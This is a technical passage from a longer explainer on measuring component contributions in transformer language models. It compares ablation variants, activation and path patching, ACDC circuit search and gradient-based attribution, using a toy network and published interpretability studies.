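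The paper's best-known figure, that eight components are enough to produce a prediction, also comes from zeroing everything else at that position. The same concern applies, although eight random components never produced the right token in any of 115 tests, so removing the components that work against a prediction isn't enough by itself to produce it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In one Llama model, a comparison group of heads scored well when all other heads were zeroed, but removing that group did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. Redundancy could explain this, and so could the removal of other heads that interfered with the task.

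### Looking for the least harmful constant

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that overwriting a component can harm a model. It can delete information the model was using, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may cause the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or give it a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so they look for a replacement value that minimizes spoofing.

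Their method, optimal ablation, writes in the same constant on every prompt and chooses the one that keeps the model's output closest to the original. If M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, M(x; a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures the difference between the two, then:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over prompts

Ablating with a* does no more damage than any other ablation that ignores the prompt. Zero ablation and mean ablation both substitute a constant, and a* is by definition at least as good as any other constant. Resampling from randomly chosen prompts amounts to choosing constants at random, so its average loss can't be lower than the loss from a*. Since a* also carries no information about the prompt, any extra damage from these methods must come from spoofing.

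The invented network shows how large the extra damage can be. If the loss is the squared change in the score and half the prompts carry the signal, the best constant for A is 0, with an average loss of 0.5. Mean ablation has a loss of 2.5 and resampling a loss of 4.25. Most of the loss from these two methods comes from the corrupted prompts, where A should be inactive but the replacement adds some of the missing signal.

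Li and Janson found similar differences in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of the loss from mean ablation and 18% of the loss from resampling. For circuits with 1,000 connections, the lowest loss they reached with optimal ablation was 62% below the lowest with mean ablation and 88% below the lowest with resampling.

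The choice of replacement value also affects how good the hand-built IOI circuit looks. When Li and Janson used other replacement values, automated searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. They take this as evidence that the human researchers had found roughly the right components and that spoofing had made their circuit look worse than it was.

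This is a good argument for using optimal ablation to measure what a model loses when it can no longer use a component's information, but a weaker one for treating the result as the component's share of control. Optimal ablation doesn't stop a backup from responding, so A still gets only 17% of the score on a clean prompt when half the prompts carry the signal. If every prompt carries it, the best constant is 4 and A's share is 0%. The method also takes more work because the best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so the experimenter has to search for them again for each circuit. Li and Janson note that some spoofing may remain, since every possible constant might convey some information to the model.

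### The 87% circuit, measured again

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how far a published share depends on the details of the ablation. They describe an ablation by six choices:

- **Granularity:** how finely the experimenter divides the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons.
- **Component type:** whether to overwrite a component's whole output, one of its connections, or a complete path from input to output.
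- **Value:** what to write in.
- **Token positions:** whether to overwrite activations at every position in the prompt or only at some.
- **Direction:** whether to damage a run on a clean prompt or repair a run on a corrupted one.
- **Set:** whether to overwrite the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Their main case was the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. To get this figure, Wang and colleagues overwrote whole heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, using about seven examples for each sentence template. They counted a head as part of the circuit only at the token positions where they thought it performed its function.

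Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time. Overwriting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also treated token positions separately, the median was well over 100%. This result especially concerned them because this version of the test best matched the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and overwriting every token position also lowered the score. Across these variations, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the isolated circuit preferred the wrong name.

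Averaging over more sentences gave higher scores. An average over a single sentence is the same as resampling, so this trend fits the lower scores that resampling produced. The order of the two names in the sentence also made a consistent difference.

Results for individual prompts also varied widely. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably come from prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero. But the wide middle range suggests that the circuit overshoots on many prompts and falls short on many others, even though the average is 87%. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should match the model on most individual prompts, not only on average.

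A second case shows how resampling can insert a wrong answer. Researchers had proposed a circuit that Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, the same as random guessing. Resampling left it at 0%, because the replacement values always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. The proposed circuit also scored 0% with resampling. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't refute the original work, which aimed only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

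These disagreements persist even when the network's algorithm is known exactly. Miller and colleagues tested tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from short programs instead of training. One of them reads a string of letters and reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head carries only one piece of information that the program uses, the position of each letter. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, so under zero ablation the connection must be part of the circuit. Resampling preserves the information, because the positions are the same in every string, so under resampling the connection can be left out.

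An earlier benchmark used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for grading three search algorithms that rely on resampling or an approximation of it. None of the algorithms fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on individual connections and graded all three against the resampling circuit instead, all three scored perfectly.

They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts also depends on the experimenter's choice of ablation and score. Both circuits for the compiled model are right, since one includes the computation that tracks positions and the other starts with the positions already tracked. Similarly, they recommend zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the decision to produce a name, and mean ablation if the researcher only wants to know how the model chooses between names. Some later researchers measure this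 dependence. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), for example, keeps a set of heads fixed and reports how their effect changes with the replacement value.

### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

Removing almost any part of a network can do some harm, so a drop in the score isn't enough to show that a circuit has a special role. The usual remedy is to remove a random set of components as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, draw the random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLPs, and subtract its effect:

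necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Comparing a circuit's removal with random removal can change the conclusion considerably. In *Circuit Condensation*, removing the IOI circuit lowered the median accuracy to 0.52, while removing equally many random connections left it at 0.98, which is strong evidence for that circuit. In the study of grammatical rules, mean ablation lowered performance by 7.88% for the selected units and by 5.82% for random units. Subtracting the random drop leaves only about a quarter of the original drop.

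Removing a circuit can do more damage than removing a random set of components even if the circuit is not specific to its task. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models, with circuits made of heads and MLPs. Removing most of these circuits did more damage than removing the random set. But with one search method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which seem to be necessary for almost everything the models do. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points.

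Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a group of neurons that passed the random control and several other checks but showed no sign of carrying information about the question. He gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, he selected 12 neurons by how much zeroing them reduced the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one.

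Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered this score by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers changed it by about 0%. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Their effects were similar when he rephrased the questions, and a group of neurons chosen on the original questions lowered the score by 24% on ten new ones. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten original questions, even after he swapped the order of the options. Someone who saw only these results could easily conclude that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

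Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the score hardly changed. This was true whether the other question had the same correct letter or a different one, and whether he used individual values or an average. The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions. Their typical size was 2.53, but on a given question they typically differed from their average over the other questions by only 0.12.

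The invented network behaves the same way when every reference prompt carries the signal. Zeroing A removes 17% of the score, but replacing A with its value from another prompt removes nothing. Yavuz's neurons seem to supply a steady signal that the model needs to answer well, but there is no evidence that they carry any information about Paris. Their share is therefore 27% if we measure how much the score depends on their output, and about 0% if we measure how much it depends on how that output varies across questions about capitals.

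The random control couldn't reveal this, because it changes which neurons the experimenter overwrites but not the values used to replace them. Yavuz recommends adding a content-matched control, which overwrites the same neurons with their values from other prompts of the same kind. If zeros do a lot of damage but matched values do none, the neurons probably contribute something required for all these prompts. If matched values also do damage, the neurons probably carry information that differs between prompts, as those in Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, seem to do.

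The experiment was small, with one model of 0.6 billion parameters, one random group per question, and interventions only at the last token of the prompt. The result also depends on which prompts count as the same kind. Other capital questions share the subject, format and two lettered options, so the control can't detect neurons that encode any of these. Replacement values from chemistry questions, or from capital questions without lettered options, could show whether the steady signal concerns geography or just the multiple-choice format.

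## Swapping activations between prompts: activation patching and path patching

Yavuz's content-matched control, which gives neurons the values they take on a similar question, is a simple case of activation patching. In activation patching, the experimenter copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The two prompts differ in a known way, so the effect on the score shows how much the component contributes to that difference.

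One measurement takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every component's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run it again on one of the two prompts, overwrite the chosen component with its stored value from the other prompt, and let everything after it recompute.

The first two runs give the clean and corrupted scores, and they serve for every component. The third gives the patched score, and the share is

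share = (patched score − baseline score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

where the baseline is the unpatched score on the prompt used in the third run. Kulumba and colleagues used this formula for the Latin trigger, with the corrupted score as the baseline. If the third run uses the clean prompt instead, a helpful component lowers the score and the numerator is negative, so flipping the sign gives the share of the behavior that the patch removes.

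### What differs between the two prompts

The choice of prompt pair determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that register the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" could locate the components that determine which fact the model recalls.

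A head's share can also depend on finer differences between the two prompts. In an IOI sentence with the names "John and Mary … John", the answer is Mary, the second name. If the other prompt has "John and Mary … Mary", the answer becomes John, the first name. If it has "Mary and John … Mary", the answer also becomes John, but it is still the second name. A head that carries only the position of the answer could get a large share with the first pair of prompts and none with the second.

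Wang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find what the S-Inhibition Heads receive from earlier heads. The earlier heads include the Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads, which detect the repeated name in different ways. Patching these earlier heads with values from sentences with different position information lowered the score at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves did. When the sentences had a different repeated name in the same position, the figure was less than 8%. So the earlier heads mostly pass on information about where the repeated name first appeared, and hardly anything about which name it is.

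Using similar prompts also holds much of the unrelated processing constant. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input to one attention head with random noise lowered this to 82.5%. Patching the head with activations from a sentence containing a different number left it at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognize that the token before the hyphen is a number. If so, a patch from another number can't disturb that function, and studying it requires a corrupted prompt without a number.

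### Breaking a behavior and restoring it

Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run and measures how much of the behavior disappears. Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run and measures how much of the behavior returns. In the invented network, the two methods give very different shares for A.

| Component | Score after noising | Share | Score after denoising | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
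| A | 5 | 17% | 4 | 67% |
| B | 6 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| C | 4 | 33% | 2 | 33% |

Noising A is the same as setting it to 0 on the clean prompt, so B responds and the share is again 17%. When an experimenter denoises A, the signal s is 0, so B outputs 0 whatever value A takes, and A's full 4 points reach the score, a share of 67%. The 17% measures how much the working network depends on A, while the 67% measures how much of the behavior A can produce in a network that has received no signal. B's share is 0 in both directions because it outputs 0 on both prompts, so copying its activation changes nothing.

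Denoising can also restore a behavior by patching only a late component, because that component's clean activation already includes the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. When the prompt is random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behavior, even though the neuron needs the head to compute its clean activation. Restoring only the head does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. In noising, by contrast, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behavior.

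A denoising share of 100% therefore means that a component carries all the information from the prompt that the behavior depends on, or a substitute for it. Other components may still contribute to the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term "cross-section of the circuit" for a set of components that restores the behavior. One circuit can have several cross-sections at different depths, each with a share of 100%.

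### AND, OR and ADDER gates

If two components feed a third, the way the third combines them determines which direction of patching will detect them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three arrangements. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Both heads output 1 when active, except in the ADDER gate, where the second outputs 1.5. If x is the sum of the two heads' outputs, the gates compute:

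- AND: max(0, x − 1)
- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)
- ADDER: max(0, x)

With zero as the corrupted value, these formulas give the heads the following shares:

| Gate | Output with both heads | First head only | Second head only | Noising shares | Denoising shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% |

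Noising one head at a time finds both inputs to the AND gate and neither input to the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Only the ADDER gate gives the same shares in both directions, and only its shares add up to 100%.

A search that makes its changes permanent does slightly better. Suppose noising the first input to an OR gate has no effect, so the search leaves that input corrupted. Noising the second input then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps that input. The search therefore finds one input to each OR gate, and which one depends on the order in which it tests them. With denoising, the same happens at AND gates.

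Chen and colleagues work out what this means for the two usual tests of a circuit. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behavior by itself contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal eliminates the behavior contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one to each AND gate. A circuit can therefore pass one test perfectly and leave out components that the other test requires.

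To see whether real models contain these arrangements, they searched GPT-2 small for circuits on three tasks (IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task). They ran three search algorithms (ACDC, a gradient-based method and one that learns which connections to keep) with noising, with denoising and with both, and compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. They labeled a connection AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both.

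They checked the labels on IOI by removing one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR connections, removing one had little effect. For ADDER connections, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. These results fit the three definitions, but the check isn't fully independent because the effect of removing single connections had already influenced the labels.

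Removing a circuit found with both directions also did noticeably more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found with noising alone. Searches that used both directions were more repeatable too. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, adding denoising reduced the average disagreement by about 22 connections for ACDC, 5 for the gradient-based method and 90 for the learned method. With 5,000 connections, the reductions were 127, 15 and 510.

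They attribute the improvement to OR gates, because a noising search has to pick one input more or less at random. This probably explains part of the improvement, but for the learned method they combined the two directions by averaging their results, which usually reduces random variation whatever its cause.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits were hardly better than the noising circuits at reproducing the model's behavior on their own. The labels also depend on the noising and denoising circuits being about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER connections that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and the procedure mislabels them as AND. Still, the labels on IOI look sensible. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions, such as Duplicate Token Heads and Previous Token Heads, while the inputs to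 an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function.

Removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate, but disabling an OR gate requires removing all of its inputs. In *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers used gate labels to choose which neurons to retrain to make models with 7 billion parameters forget hazardous information.

A search that uses both noising and denoising can still miss relevant components. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as inputs to an OR gate, but the comparison fits only if the backup is already active on the clean prompt. B is inactive on the clean prompt, so it gets 0% from both noising and denoising. A suppresses B, which is closer to a NOT gate than to any of the three gates.

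### Patching a single connection

Activation patching changes what a component sends to everything after it. Path patching changes only what it sends along chosen connections. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the IOI circuit, and for one sending head and one receiving head it works as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store every head's activation.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. MLPs and the final rescaling recompute. Record the input that reaches the receiver.
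3. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back at its clean value. Give the receiver the recorded input, and let the receiver and everything after it recompute.

The second run isolates the sender's direct effect on the receiver, because no other head can respond to the change. The third run measures how that effect changes the score. If the receiver is the output, the second run already gives the answer.

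Because the MLPs recompute in the second run, a "direct" connection between two heads can pass through MLPs. An experimenter who also froze the MLPs would measure a narrower connection and could get a different share. More generally, what counts as a direct interaction depends on how the experimenter divides the network into components, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out.

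Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward. They first patched the connection from each head to the output and found three heads whose corruption lowered the score sharply, which they named Name Mover Heads. Next, they patched connections from earlier heads to the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Patching the connections from four of these heads, which they named S-Inhibition Heads, made the Name Movers attend noticeably more to John. They then patched the connections into the S-Inhibition Heads and found the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads.

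Ordinary activation patching would have ranked these heads by importance without showing which heads send information to which others. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two different circuits that it can't tell apart. In one, component X affects the output only through component Y. In the other, X affects the output directly, and Y also reads from X and strengthens or weakens the effect. Patching X and Y as whole components can give the same results for both circuits, even though only the second has a direct connection from X to the output.

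Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method from single connections to complete paths between the prompt and the output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input, and then give the clean prompt to some copies and the corrupted prompt to the others. The invented network has four paths, so its score becomes

score = 4s₁ + s₂ × max(0, 3 − 4s₃) + 2s₄

Here s₁ is the signal that reaches the output through A alone, s₂ through B alone, s₃ through A and then B, and s₄ through C. Setting all four to 1 gives the clean score of 6, and setting all four to 0 gives the corrupted score of 0. The two signals that pass through A are s₁ and s₃.

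| Route from A | Score after noising | Share | Score after denoising | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output (s₁) | 2 | 67% | 4 | 67% |
| Through B (s₃) | 9 | −50% | 0 | 0% |
| Both | 5 | 17% | 4 | 67% |

Noising the direct route changes the score by −4, noising the route through B changes it by +3, and noising both changes it by −1. These are the direct, indirect and total effects calculated earlier for removing A.

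The table also shows why noising and denoising give different results. Both attribute 67% to the direct route. They differ only on the route through B, which contributes −50% when the signal is present and 0% when it is absent.

### Why a route can have a negative share

A route has a negative share if corrupting it raises the score. This can happen when one component suppresses another that would have raised the score, as A does with B. The information A sends to B lowers the score by 3 points on every clean run, so replacing it restores those points.

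A component can also directly lower the right answer's logit, as the two Negative Name Mover Heads do in the IOI task. They attend to names as the Name Movers do but have the opposite effect, so corrupting their direct connections to the output substantially increased the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident, which would reduce its loss when it picks the wrong name, so a negative share is not necessarily a fault left by training.

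A small total can hide two large effects when one of them is negative. A's total of 17% is the sum of 67% along one route and −50% along another. If training or an experimenter disabled B, A's total would rise to 67% even though A had not changed.

### Searching through the connections

Testing each component takes one patched run. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so testing them all takes 156 runs for each pair of prompts. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 connections in the same model when each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Testing these one at a time takes roughly 200 times as many runs.

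There are too many complete paths to test each one. At each of the 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths, or about 95 quadrillion, even before separating token positions. Researchers therefore test groups of paths, or test connections and infer the paths from them.

ACDC, the search algorithm that Bayat Makou and colleagues used on their copying task, automates the backward trace that Wang and colleagues did by hand. Conmy and colleagues designed it to start at the output and corrupt the incoming connections one by one. If G is the full model, H is what remains of it so far and H′ is H without the connection under test, ACDC removes the connection permanently when

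KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ

where the threshold τ sets how much additional divergence is acceptable. The algorithm then does the same for each component that still has a connection to the output. It never goes back to an earlier decision, so it needs at most one test per connection. Comparing every possible set of connections would be hopeless, since 32,000 connections form 2³²⁰⁰⁰ sets.

On the invented network, ACDC would first test the connections from A, B and C to the output. If we use the change in score instead of KL divergence, corrupting A's connection lowers the score by 4 points, corrupting C's lowers it by 2, and corrupting B's leaves it unchanged, so the algorithm drops B. It then doesn't need to test the connection from A to B, because B no longer connects to the output. The result is the circuit of A and C that had a faithfulness of 1 earlier, and it leaves out both the backup and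 the route worth −50%.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, it kept nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. The IOI run took eight minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor, using 50 sentences and a simpler graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that gradient-based approximations are much faster because they need only two forward passes and one backward pass.

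ACDC is less good at finding components with negative shares. The nine IOI heads it found did not include the Negative Name Movers. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold by a factor of about 14, the algorithm found them, but it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. With logit difference as the score, it didn't find the negative heads at any threshold, because removing a negative head improves the logit difference. In an early version of the search, the remaining circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run.

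Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on an OR gate, and it found only one of the two inputs, as Chen and colleagues' later analysis predicts. A gradient-based method found neither. The order in which ACDC tests connections can also matter in trained models, and on one task Conmy and colleagues had to change it to get better results.

### What connections add to a list of components

Two circuits can contain the same heads and still account for very different amounts of a behavior. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". In the simplest explanation, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it, and a later head uses this record to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed it.

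They tested the explanation on a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, using 100,000 passages of ordinary web text. Two heads in the second layer seemed to do the copying, and one in the first layer recorded previous tokens. The experimenters kept the clean text on the paths that the explanation called important, replaced the text on the other paths through the copying heads, and measured how far the loss moved. The loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Their measure was

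proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss with only the important paths intact) / (average change with none of those paths intact)

They averaged the absolute values of the changes, so a gain on one token could not cancel a loss on another. The result can fall below 0%, which here means that the explanation predicts the model's loss worse than one in which the copying heads do nothing, not that a route lowers the score.

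The simplest explanation accounted for only 28.2%. The copying heads also read the current token through first-layer heads, and adding those paths raised the figure to 48.6%. Letting the copying heads match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The experimenters then examined the predictions the explanation still got wrong and noticed that one of the copying heads also makes earlier words more likely to recur, whether or not the sequence repeats. Adding the paths for this behavior raised the total to 73.5%.

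The two copying heads were the same throughout, so a list of important heads might have looked complete from the start. The first figure was low because paths were missing, some of which carried a different behavior. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that even a high figure shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If identical components determined an output by majority vote, any set with more than half of them would explain 100%, and the rest would appear to contribute nothing.

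Selecting individual connections instead of whole heads can also make a circuit smaller without making it worse. For the docstring task, earlier researchers had proposed a circuit of eight heads in a four-layer model. Including every connection among these heads gave a circuit with 464 connections and a KL divergence of 0.83 from the full model. ACDC found one with 98 connections and a divergence of 0.67. The earlier researchers had added another head because it improved performance, and ACDC showed how that head fitted into the circuit.

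ACDC did less well with a head that performs two functions in this task, each at a different token position. The earlier researchers had separated the two functions by measuring each position individually. Conmy and colleagues tested each connection at all positions together to save time, so their circuit shows that the head matters but not that it has two functions.

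## Estimating effects from gradients and direct contributions

Exact patching takes at least one run for each component or connection, which becomes impractical in a large model. Attribution methods estimate the same effects from a few ordinary runs, without overwriting any activation. They are useful for finding components worth testing, but the share of the output they assign to a component can be badly wrong, especially if the component has a backup.

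### What a component writes to the output

Direct logit attribution splits the score into the amounts that the components write, with the rescaling factor σ held at its value from the run. For the IOI task, let w_Mary and w_John be the columns of W that produce the two names' logits. Component i then adds this much to the logit difference:

direct contribution = hᵢ · (w_Mary − w_John) / σ

A single run gives this number for every component. These numbers and the contribution of the original encoding add up to the full score. In the invented network, A writes 4 points, C writes 2 and B writes nothing, so their shares are 67%, 33% and 0%.

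Direct logit attribution measures the direct effect of setting each component to zero while everything else stays frozen. It therefore attributes little to components that work through others, such as the S-Inhibition Heads, and attributes most of their effect to the Name Movers.

### From patching to gradients

Attribution patching also estimates indirect effects. Suppose a component's activation is a on the clean prompt and a + δ on the corrupted one. Let M(a) be the score as a function of that activation, with everything downstream free to recompute. Exact patching measures

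Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Taylor's theorem expands the patched score around the clean activation:

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the activation changes. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which the gradient itself changes, and Φ(δ) is whatever remains. Subtracting M(a) and dropping the last two terms leaves the attribution patching estimate:

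Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The estimate is the gradient times the change in activation. It is exact if the score changes linearly between the two activations.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all components in one backward pass. Attribution patching therefore needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are.

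Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections. For a connection from component i to component j, the estimated contribution is

(clean activation of i − corrupted activation of i) · (gradient of the score with respect to the input of j)

EAP still needs only one backward pass for each prompt pair. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that EAP scored all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds, using one Nvidia L40S processor.

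### A backup that the gradient misses

On the clean prompt, the invented network's score depends on A as follows:

M(A) = A + max(0, 3 − A) + 2

The slope is 1 when A is above 3. Below 3, B makes up every point that A loses, so the slope is 0. A's clean value is 4 and its corrupted value is 0, so attribution patching multiplies a slope of 1 by a change of −4 and predicts a loss of 4 points. Exact noising gives a loss of 1 point. The estimated share is 67% and the exact share is 17%. They differ because B starts to compensate only when A falls below 3, which the gradient at 4 doesn't reflect.

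EAP correctly assigns 4 points to the direct connection from A to the output, but it assigns 0 to the connection from A to B, for which exact patching gives −3. In the denoising direction, where B never responds, the slope stays at 1 from 0 to 4, so the estimate for A matches the exact effect of 4 points.

Integrated gradients deals with the kink by averaging the gradient along the whole path between the two activations:

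Δ = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt

For a smooth function, or one with a few kinks like this, the formula is exact by the fundamental theorem of calculus. As A falls from 4 to 0, the slope is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is ¼, so the estimate is ¼ × −4 = −1, which matches exact noising.

In practice, experimenters sample the gradient at a limited number of values. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses ten evenly spaced values, which for A would be 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 4. Three of them lie above the kink, so the estimate is 1.2 points instead of 1.

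The number of backward passes grows quickly if each component needs its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one processor for a single task. EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution with integrated gradients, changes all components together, so ten steps take only ten backward passes.

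If the signal s fades gradually from 1 to 0 in the invented network, B's own signal is already weaker by the time A falls below 3, so the backup compensates for less of the loss. EAP-IG averages the gradient over this fade and gives A 2.9 points, or 48%, which is between its 17% share from noising and its 67% share from denoising.

EAP-IG's results can also change with the prompts or the method's settings, according to a variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026) that Zhang and Wang cite. A single EAP-IG ranking is therefore weak evidence that the same components would rank highest with another sample.

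### Correcting for curvature

Comparing the Taylor expansion with the estimate shows what attribution patching leaves out:

error = Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Zhang and Wang calculate the first of these terms and add it to the estimate. They never have to construct the enormous matrix H, because a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly.

The correction is exact when the score is a quadratic function of the activation. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which the same input x feeds both factors of a product, as happens when an attention head multiplies queries by keys. Let the factors be 4x and 5x, with x = 3. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting x to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient is 120, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true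 value. The second derivative is 40, so the correction is ½ × 40 × 3² = 180, and subtracting it from 360 gives the true drop of 180.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to judge whether an estimate is trustworthy. Their reliability score is

R̃ = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the product example, R̃ is 180/360 = 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.3 they often use.

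For component A, the second derivative at the clean activation is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 4 points. R̃ is also 0, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is reliable when it is four times too large. Zhang and Wang's error bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the score is twice continuously differentiable along the whole path from the clean to the patched activation, and that its second derivatives change at a limited rate (the Hessian is Lipschitz). At A = 3 the slope jumps from 1 to 0, so even the first derivative doesn't exist there.

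Most of the models tested use smooth functions in place of such kinks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If B uses GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2's neurons, R̃ for A rises to 0.45, which is high enough to flag. The correction then lowers the estimate from 4.3 points to 2.4, but the exact effect is 0.8. If A wrote 8 points on the clean prompt instead of 4, the estimate would be 8 and the exact effect about 5, but R̃ would be only about 0.0001. R̃ would be this low because GELU is nearly straight around the clean activation and bends only farther away.

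A multi-step version of the correction divides the path into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and second-order term at the start of each. For smooth functions, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². For A in the original network, five steps start at 4, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. The slope is 1 at only the first two of these points, so the estimate is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points.

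| Estimate of A's effect under noising | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 4 | 67% |
| Attribution patching | 4 | 67% |
| Attribution patching, one-step correction | 4 | 67% |
| Attribution patching, five-step correction | 1.6 | 27% |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | 1.2 | 20% |
| Integrated gradients, whole path | 1 | 17% |
| Integrated gradients, whole signal fading | 2.9 | 48% |
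| Exact noising | 1 | 17% |

### How large the errors are in real models

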